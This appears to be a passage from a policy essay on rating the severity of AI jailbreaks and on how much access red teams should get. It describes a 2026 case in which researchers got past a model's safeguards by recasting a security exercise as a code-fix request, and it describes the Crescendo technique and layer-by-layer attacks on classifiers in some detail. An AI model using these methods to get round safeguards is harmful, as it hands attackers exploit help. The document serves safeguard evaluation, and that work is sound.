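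Under CVSS, a scorer who thinks the jailbreak did not harm the system gives it an impact of zero, which makes the base score 0.0. A scorer who counts the forbidden answer as a low loss of integrity gets an impact of 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives a base score of 5.3, which CVSS labels "medium".

| How the scorer describes the attack | Base score |
|---|---|
| No loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | 0.0 |
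| Low loss of integrity | 5.3 |
| Low loss of integrity, counting her account as a privilege | 4.3 |
| Low loss of integrity, with an attack that works only under special conditions | 3.7 |
| High loss of confidentiality, because the chatbot prints other customers' messages | 7.5 |

The scores in the first two rows are both defensible. Microsoft's researchers discovered Crescendo, a technique that leads a model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking questions. Microsoft said these attacks defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the AI system itself. That description supports a score of 0.0. Zhou and colleagues, who treat a model's departure from its provider's policy as a failure of integrity, would have reason to prefer 5.3.

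Neither figure depends on what the chatbot wrote. An insult and a recipe for nerve gas would both score 5.3 if the provider had banned both. The people a weapon might injure don't use the chatbot or own any part of it, so CVSS has no place to record harm to them. Its setting for damage beyond the vulnerable component would raise the score from 5.3 to 5.8, but that setting covers only other computing resources. If somebody used an exploit written by the chatbot against a hospital, the flaw in the hospital's software would get its own CVSS score.

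CVSS also barely distinguishes attacks by difficulty. Its complexity metric has only two values, so a jailbreak that costs $58 to find and one that costs over $14,000 can be at most one step apart. These simplifications are reasonable in a tool that helps companies decide which of their own systems to patch first, but they make CVSS a poor guide to how much to worry about a jailbreak.

### Judging a jailbreak by its consequences

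In June 2024 Microsoft suggested instead that the guardrail an attacker gets around determines how severe a jailbreak is. According to Kumari, the company thinks people should judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not just by the technique. On this view, a jailbreak that matters little in a chatbot that writes birthday poems may matter a great deal in an agent that can issue refunds.

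This principle seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to measure severity. For example, it doesn't settle whether help with a cyber attack is worse than the loss of one customer's records. Microsoft's own severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities exclude harmful content, which the company treats as a separate matter, so it has applied the principle most fully to attacks that reach someone else's data.

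A numerical alternative comes from 0DIN, a programme set up by Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and fidelity measures how well the output meets the request. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

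The formula usefully measures how widely a technique works, including across companies, which a single developer might neglect. But it does not account for what the attacker could already have obtained elsewhere. For example, if developers had forbidden their models from reciting a school chemistry textbook, a jailbreak that made every model do so could score highly.

### The suspension of Fable 5

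The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about which of these to measure. Anthropic released the model publicly on 9 June 2026. It claimed that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public release therefore depended on safeguards to keep this ability out of ordinary users' reach.

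Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards to obtain several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they did it by rephrasing a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code. This very simple contextual reasoning attack gave the model an innocent purpose for the same work.

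The government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

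Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave attackers no new ability. In its tests, three less capable models (Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so attackers would have had this ability even without Fable 5. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor "at most" and called the government's response outsized, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

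The tests are good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, since a method that gets one borderline request past the safeguards might, with more work, get a dangerous one past them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but officials could hardly have known that three days after the release. Anthropic's post also gives no detail about how much help the weaker models received, and a model finds a flaw much more easily when a tester has already pointed it to the right part of a program.

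The government's action makes more sense if officials were thinking about what the model could do without its safeguards. Techzine mentions a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Someone who believed this and knew that the public product contained the same model could find any gap in its safeguards alarming, even if the first outputs obtained through it were harmless. This is close to Microsoft's 2024 position that severity depends on the guardrail. Anthropic, by contrast, assessed the outputs that had been obtained and compared them with what other models could do.

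Both questions are sensible, but at different times. On the day a report arrives, nobody knows how far a technique extends, so a temporary restriction on a very capable model can be reasonable. After two weeks of tests that find nothing older models couldn't do, the case for keeping the restriction is much weaker. Lifting it on 30 June was consistent with that.

The form of the order is harder to defend. A jailbreak works for users of any nationality, so barring foreigners would have left the jailbreak available to anyone in America entitled to use the model. It would also have shut out foreign programmers who wanted to repair their own software. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not apply it as written.

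Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

The new classifier stops nearly every use of the reported technique, by Anthropic's figures, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about those models, the classifier took almost nothing away from attackers, and programmers bore most of the inconvenience. It would have substantially protected the public only if the technique could have enabled more than Amazon had shown.

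### Safety margins, and narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor partly because of where the request fell relative to the classifiers' boundary. In July 2026 it published the categories those classifiers use for cyber security.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
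| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

An activity is "dual use" if attackers and defenders both need it. A company that hires testers to attack its network wants them to develop exploits, and a tester's request for help looks much the same as a criminal's. The classifier can check the text of the request but not whether the user has the network owner's permission.

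A classifier will therefore make mistakes, and its developer can choose which kind to risk. Suppose the classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful. If the service blocks requests at 80% or above, it will let some harmful ones through. Lowering the threshold to 20% will catch more of those but also block many honest programmers. The safety margin is the extra harmless requests that a cautious developer chooses to block.

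If the classifier has a safety margin, a user can get past it without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing one kind of exploit, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

This distinction is helpful, but it lets a boundary set by the developer affect how serious a failure sounds. Anthropic set the margin, so it also decided which successful attacks had only entered it. To check, an outsider would need to know what the model had produced and whether it would help an attacker.

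A developer can't be sure that its model has no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has used one to get that model's help with cyber attacks.

They also warn that narrower jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk domains. How much breadth matters depends on the harm. Someone making a chemical weapon needs many answers, but a cyber attacker may need only one new flaw in software that millions of organisations use, so a jailbreak that works once could be enough.

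### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Alongside those categories, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

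The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available;
- breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

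The capability gain axis concerns expertise in cyber security, while the weaponisation axis concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to professional hackers, but needs a very experienced prompt writer to make it succeed, would score high on capability gain and low on weaponisation.

The highest score for capability gain is 4, for output that is at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs the skill to judge which two. The espionage group GTG-1002 had this problem when Claude overstated its findings.

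If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. CVSS similarly gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0.0, however easy it is to exploit. Anthropic's scale in effect measures benefit to the attacker instead of damage to the system, so it can register a jailbreak that CVSS can't.

Otherwise the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total to a level. The scorer may not lower this level but may raise it if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak produced one critical vulnerability in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon. This makes it somewhat harder for a company to play down an embarrassing report, though the company can still give low scores on the axes.

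Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In one hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. Anthropic rates this case as severe. If the same thing happened today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, the model's behaviour would be essentially the same, but the capability gain and the CJS level would be zero.

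Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0 because a base score describes the flaw and doesn't change when scanners improve. The two scales disagree because they measure different things. A company still running the old software is in serious danger from Log4Shell, but a model that can find the flaw adds nothing to that danger.

By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests were fair, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would have had a capability gain of zero or close to it. That helps explain why the company wanted a common scale, which it said governments could use to decide when to act and developers could use to decide which reports to deal with first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity.

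### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of an industry framework that also grades cyber jailbreaks. Kumari lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS and reports that ratings run from 0 to 3. The Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited public comments until 21 December.

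The Forum's four factors closely match Anthropic's axes, with new names for three of them. The ratings are coarser, which should make it easier for two scorers to agree, but some unequal jailbreaks will get the same rating. The more important change is that capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall result, and the other factors can adjust it only within those limits.

This corrects a weakness in Anthropic's draft, where capability gain had the last word only when it was zero. Above zero it was one number in a sum. Consider two jailbreaks:

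| Axis | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 0 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Jailbreak A gives an expert a dangerous new ability but works on one target, takes great skill and remains secret. Jailbreak B gives an attacker slightly more than existing tools do, and is a little broader, easier and better known. Their scores add up to the same total, so Anthropic's draft would put them at the same initial level unless the scorer used the discretion to raise A. The Forum's framework would limit how far A's rating could fall, because its gain is large, and how high B's could rise, because its gain is small.

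Giving capability gain this much weight can understate the severity of a technique that helps only beginners, and only a little, but might do a lot of damage if thousands of people used it. The cyber thresholds in the Forum members' safety frameworks mostly concern help for people with little skill, while Anthropic's top score depends on what a jailbreak does for experts. A jailbreak could therefore matter a good deal under a developer's safety framework but receive only a moderate severity rating.

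Both scales also leave out the user who gets chemical-weapon instructions from a chatbot, because they cover only cyber jailbreaks. Capability gain could in principle apply to chemistry too, but it would be harder to measure. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but can't safely test a nerve agent.

### The trouble with a moving baseline

Capability gain doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model's output. An exploit obtained by prompting would give the same gain as the same exploit obtained by stealing the model's weights, although the thief would also have the model, which could produce much more. This makes the measure useful for comparing attacks that would get very different CVSS scores. For the same reason, a severity level based on it doesn't show what a company needs to repair.

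The baseline is harder to settle. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak to tools the attacker already has, including scanners and comparable models in public use. The result depends heavily on whether the comparison uses what those models do for an ordinary user or what they do after a jailbreak. If jailbroken behaviour counts, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that costs $58 to find lowers the severity of similar failures at every other company.

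Developers could underestimate how serious jailbreaks are if each scores jailbreaks of its own model against what the others' models already provide. Suppose two pharmacies on the same street both sell a restricted medicine without asking for a prescription. Closing either one would change little, because customers could go next door, so each has a capability gain of zero. Yet closing both would cut off the supply. Similarly, each developer would have less reason to improve its safeguards while the others' remained weak.

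Two baselines would be better than one for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A company deciding which jailbreak to fix immediately should compare it with everything attackers can already get, including weakly protected models. A regulator deciding what all companies must achieve should exclude abilities that are available only because another developer's safeguards are poor. Both baselines should include openly downloadable models, since nobody can withdraw them.

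A falling severity score for individual jailbreaks can also mislead people, because the overall risk of cyber attack can rise at the same time. In the Log4Shell example, the gain from the jailbreak falls because scanners caught up, and defenders use scanners too. When other AI models catch up instead, each new jailbreak adds less, but more attackers may have the ability than before.

Discoverability has a similar problem. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on that axis, so a company can lower its jailbreaks' severity ratings by requiring finders to sign non-disclosure agreements and enforcing those agreements. Secrecy does reduce the immediate danger, but an attacker may find the technique independently, and the score would not rise until the company learned that this had happened.

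This gives the scorer considerable discretion, and the companies being scored have written most of the scoring criteria. Anthropic drafted the first scale with other firms, including the one whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, and the Forum represents the developers. Techzine described Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

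Developers have good reason to be involved, since they know their models and safeguards best, and software companies contributed to CVSS too. But an outsider can often recalculate a CVSS score from a public description of a flaw, while checking a capability gain requires the jailbreak, access to the model as it was at the time, and enough expertise to test other models fairly. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models may well be correct, but few people outside the company and the government could have repeated it.

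The government has not offered a public alternative. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed a framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Its author defends some secrecy because knowing early what models can do may have strategic value, but doubts that the government has much of a method to hide yet. But without seeing the government's criteria, developers can't predict which jailbreak will get their next model suspended.

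In a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI announced a different kind of standard, which defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It measures whether known techniques succeed, not how much they would help an attacker, so a company can't pass by pointing to a competitor's weaker model. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't make a model secure. Developers also can't use such a test to judge how urgent a new jailbreak is. That still requires an estimate of the capability gain, preferably by someone the developer doesn't employ.

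## What access a red team should assume

A red team tests a model's safeguards by attacking them, and it has to agree with the developer on what its members may use. A team with a month and the model's weights will almost certainly break a model that another team may report is safe after sending each dangerous request once. Readers can learn little from either result unless the team also reports what access it had. The developer should consider who will attack the service and give the testers at least the access those people have.

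### The patient customer

Most attackers of a public service have an ordinary customer account or can open one in a few minutes. They can keep trying for weeks after a refusal, and open another account if the provider closes theirs. They can also spend money, and a few hundred dollars was enough to find a universal jailbreak for two of the four flagship models that FAR.AI tested. They can read what other people have published, too. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

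A red team should start with ordinary user access, patience, money, multiple accounts and knowledge of published techniques. The realistic number of accounts depends on how the provider checks its customers. The team should have dozens if anyone can sign up with an e-mail address, but only a few if the provider checks identity documents first. In that case, somebody should separately test how hard the check is to fool.

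NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, advises developers to give a red team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. It also advises them to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker.

That still leaves open which attacker is relevant. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It describes outside intruders as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no initial access, which is close to RAND's class OC3. For misuse, however, companies that sign the code promise only to match the abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and each company decides who those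 actors are. A company that assumes a casual amateur will run a much easier test than one that assumes GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group that used ordinary Claude accounts.

For the most dangerous subjects, it would be reasonable to assume that attackers have the same resources, ten people and €1 million, whether they target the model's safety behaviour or try to break into the system. A group with those resources has no reason to break in if it can get what it wants from a chat window.

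### Assuming too little

A single-prompt test is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't let the attacker try again. In Cisco's study, GPT-5.4 failed on fewer than 3% of single messages but on about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Single-prompt tests can also make a provider look worse than it is, because if every request comes from a fresh account, the provider's monitoring has no pattern to detect.

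Testing only for intrusion misses attacks that use legitimate access. Penetration testers may correctly report that they couldn't reach a developer's servers or model weights, yet a customer could still persuade the model to write an exploit. NIST's draft defines unauthorised access as intrusion into something a person has no permission to reach, and unauthorised use as misuse of access the person legitimately has, for example by jailbreaking a model. It recommends penetration testing for the first and red-teaming of the safeguards for the second. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar division and leaves out measures against model theft.

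A developer can also weaken a test by holding testers to its terms of service, because attackers ignore those terms, while testers who obey them can't ask for forbidden material. NIST suggests that developers consider waiving both the terms and any legal liability, which would also spare honest testers the uncertainty they face under hacking laws.

### What 300 failures show

Even a long run of failed attacks supports a weaker claim than it seems to. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get one dangerous answer, and the service blocks them all. Assume for now that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^300. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the team sets that chance to 5%:

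(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true rate were 1% or more, the team would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

If the true rate were 1%, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

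Ten accounts sending 20 messages each could make those attempts. The 87% is roughly the worst case that the test hasn't ruled out, and the true rate could be far below 1% or even zero.

The team could try to support a stronger claim, for example that an attacker who makes 200 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt would then have to be below about 0.026%. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 11,700 attempts without a success, nearly 60 times as many as the attacker makes. The team would probably need a program to make that many attempts, rather than a few people typing by hand.

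All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. If the team's 300 messages are rewordings of one idea, they may all fail for the same reason. They are then closer to one attempt than to 300, and provide little evidence about whether an attacker with a different idea would succeed.

An attacker who adapts also breaks the assumption, because her chance of success rises as she learns from refusals. The 1% bound describes the attacks the team made against this service, and her later attacks may be of a kind the team never tried. Running more of the same kinds of attack would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it apply to her.

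### Attacking the safeguards one at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed how much more an attacker can achieve by working on a system's safeguards one at a time. They built a small service from openly available parts, with one classifier screening requests, a model answering them, and a second classifier screening the replies. They set the classifiers strictly enough to block 15% of harmless requests, which most products couldn't tolerate. They then tried persuasive rewordings of requests for help with weapons, and none succeeded in 40 independent attempts at each request. When they instead attacked each safeguard separately and kept what had worked against each, their best attack succeeded on 71% of the requests.

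A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported a perfect result. The second attack didn't require the weights or a break-in. It did require knowing which safeguard had blocked a request, and McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access on this basis:

- Separable access: the attacker can run each safeguard, and the model, on its own.
- Semi-separable access: the attacker has to send everything through the whole service, but can tell which part blocked it.
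- Inseparable access: the attacker learns only that the request failed.

The attack that reached 71% used semi-separable access. An outsider can have any of the three kinds of access without seeing inside the model, so the label "black-box" doesn't distinguish between them. It would be odd for a commercial service to give full separable access, because an attacker who could run the model alone wouldn't need to get past its classifiers. But some companies offer a classifier as a separate product, and an attacker can practise on that.

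A combination lock shows why the difference matters. Suppose a lock has two dials with 100 positions each. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, 200 tries are enough. In the same way, suppose that one attempt in 100 gets past a classifier and, independently, one in 100 persuades the model. An attacker who has to do both at once needs about 10,000 attempts on average. One who can tell which part blocked her needs only about 200, provided that the two solutions work together. (They don't always. In the *STACK* experiments, the text that defeated the classifiers made the model's answers somewhat less useful.)

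A red team should assume semi-separable access unless the provider has evidence that users can't tell its safeguards apart. McKenzie and colleagues report that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which part of the system had blocked a request, and that users could infer this for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and the providers may have changed this since. The researchers recommend making refusals look the same whichever part produces them.

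Hiding this information helps but doesn't fully prevent the attack. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues prepared their attack on a substitute service that they fully controlled, then used it on the target and succeeded on 33% of the requests. That figure slightly overstates the attacker's success because, to save time, the researchers chose the most promising candidates by checking them against the target's separate parts. They also say this version wouldn't work against a classifier that reads a reply while the model is still writing it.

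The two attacks cost about $1,000 and $30 in computing, not counting the considerable cost of earlier trials. The target was a small open model with small classifiers, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to how a flagship product would fare. But McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking them part by part.

### Why testers should have more than attackers

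*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving testers more access than an attacker has. It recommends access to the model's weights and internal signals, and to what it calls "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. One reason it gives is that a finite number of queries can show that failures exist but can't, without further assumptions, show that there are none. The 300 failed attempts, for example, don't by themselves show that every attack would fail.

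Deeper access also saves time. A red team may be a handful of people with a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the service is open. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to complying, while a customer has to find them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of that calculation. NIST also accepts that if a red team has less time or skill than the attackers it stands in for, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or by dividing the task into smaller pieces.

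Customers may later be able to exploit a fault that only someone with the weights can find today. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with full access to an open model and then worked on the closed ones. Testers with access to the target's own weights have a better chance of finding such faults first. They can also fine-tune a copy to see which dangerous abilities the refusal training hid. The developer should know this before it offers fine-tuning to customers, and in case the weights leak.

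The third benefit is that testers can find out which layer failed, or whether a single layer is stopping every attack. Imagine two services that block every attack in a test. In one, the classifier and the model would each have stopped the attacks alone. In the other, only the classifier stops them, and the model would answer anyone who got past it. The two look the same from a chat window, but a new way past the classifier would defeat the second service's protection and might do little to the first's. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box access prevents auditors from studying filters separately from the rest of a system.

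UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* supports testing parts separately because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. The institute proposes combining the separate results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would overstate that effort if the attacker can tell which layer stopped her.

Deeper access is better for finding faults than for deciding whether a model passes. If testers may erase a model's refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, a model that relies on trained refusal will probably fail, but that doesn't show whether a customer could get the same result with text. Querying a model can't guarantee that it won't fail, and deeper access doesn't provide that guarantee either. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that some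 failures won't occur, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a model this way at scale.

### Objections to deeper access

Each additional tester who holds a copy of the weights increases the risk of a leak or theft. A test of whether customers can misuse a model could therefore lead to someone stealing the weights and running the model without any of the service's safeguards.

Casper and colleagues propose three ways to reduce this risk. Developers could let testers analyse the model remotely without being able to copy it. They could have testers work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. They could also use contracts and professional rules like those that bind financial auditors. Remote access is hard to design because some outputs that look harmless could let a tester reconstruct the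 weights. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Even if so, auditors still add some risk because they don't replace the employees.

A developer may also want to keep the workings of its classifiers confidential. UK AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that developers needn't share all of them with everyone involved. Testers, in turn, have reason to keep their questions from the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the questions can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Under the EU code, companies therefore promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without express permission.

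This promise also prevents the provider from monitoring the evaluators' conversations, and monitoring is one of the safeguards. Outside evaluators who want to know whether the provider would have caught them have to let it analyse their conversations for that part of the test.

Deeper access can overstate the danger, and this is the most important objection to it when interpreting results. A jailbreak that works only with the classifiers switched off is a fault in the model, but no customer can use it against the service. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, want researchers to prioritise realistic threat models and the safety of whole systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and defends it because its results reflect how the system would behave in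 practice.

This is a good reason to report such faults carefully, but testers still have reason to look for them. They can search with deep access and then try to reproduce what they find through the public interface. NIST similarly recommends determining the minimum level of access at which a red team succeeds. The developer has to fix a fault immediately if an attacker can exploit it from a chat window, but has more time if the attacker must hold the weights. In the latter case, the developer also has a further reason to guard the weights.

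A test through the public interface can also overstate the danger. A provider may exempt the testers' accounts from suspension so that they can finish their work, an exemption real attackers don't get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could correct for this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.) Each tester produces a curve relating hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards that it assessed separately, such as account bans.

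Suppose a tester sends 500 suspicious requests before finding a jailbreak, and the provider normally closes an account after 50. An attacker would need ten accounts to do the same. If each account takes an hour to set up, the bans add ten hours to the attack. If strict identity checks raise that to a week per account, the bans add ten weeks, although the model is no better at refusing.

### What official guidance gives testers

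UK AISI's guidance sets out five steps for a developer: state what its safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute considers it valuable to name the attackers and assumptions in the first step. This order matters because a developer that chose its attacker after seeing the results could choose one its model had resisted. The institute also wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess it.

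The EU code is more specific about access. Companies that sign it promise their evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, its raw numerical outputs, its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and the version with the fewest safety measures. They promise the same access to independent outside evaluators who pass background checks and agree to protect confidential information.

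These are generous terms, but "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the developer a lot of discretion. A company can also do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

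The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about 160 hours for one person working full time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, requires much more testing of models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer has to verify that red-teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. Fitting 3,000 hours into 20 business days would take 19 full-time testers. METR says the draft doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but thousands of hours seems reasonable for such models. AISI's experts needed only several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a leading system of 2025.

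Hours of red teaming are a crude measure of how thorough the testing was, since a large team can spend thousands of hours on variations of a few ideas. A developer that reports hours should also report who the testers were, what access they had and whether they could adapt their attacks.

### Tests with the safeguards off, and tests with tools

Some evaluators test a model with its safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what it can do. They often use a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. If such a model writes a working exploit, the result shows how much depends on the safeguards and on the security of the weights, but it isn't a jailbreak.

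If a model has little dangerous ability, neither a jailbreak nor a theft would gain an attacker much. But evaluators may underestimate that ability, because people with more time or better software might get more out of the same model. NIST advises evaluators to account for that difference. It also suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product, since evaluators can learn something different from each test.

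A model with tools must be tested as part of the finished product. An attack like EchoLeak could remain possible even if a penetration test of the network and a jailbreak test of the model both found no problems, because EchoLeak depended on how several programs with valid permissions interacted. Testers need to attack the model, its tools and its permissions as one system, preferably in an isolated copy with invented data. Some testers should act as the user, and others as a stranger who can only plant text in an e-mail or web page. The EU code partly supports this approach, because it commits companies to evaluating a model with the kind of tool access they expect it to have in use.

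Testers should also skip persuading the agent and use its tools directly, with its own login, to find out the worst it could do if completely misled.

The table matches the main kinds of attacker with tests. In the capability test, a "pass" means that the evaluators found little dangerous ability.

| Attacker | Access | Test | What a pass supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
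| Casual customer | Ordinary access and a set of published techniques | Scripted attacks on the whole service | Those techniques don't work reliably | Resistance to people who adapt |
| Patient customer or group | Ordinary access, many accounts, money and time | An adaptive red team attacks the whole service, with account bans in force or corrected for | A jailbreak probably takes similar attackers more effort than the team spent | That no jailbreak exists, or that new techniques will fail |
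| Later attacker with better techniques | Unknown, so testers get the weights and each safeguard separately | A search for faults, repeated through the public interface | Skilled testers found no serious fault even with extra help | A success rate for customers |
| Thief who already has the weights | Full control of a copy, with no external safeguards | Capability test with safeguards off | The model adds little to what attackers can already do | That the safeguards work |
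| Intruder | None at the start | Penetration test of networks, staff and premises | The break-in methods that the testers tried don't work | That the model refuses dangerous requests |
| Stranger who plants text | Content that an agent will read | Joint test of the model, its tools and its permissions | The planted text caused no serious harm in that set-up | Safety with other tools or wider permissions |
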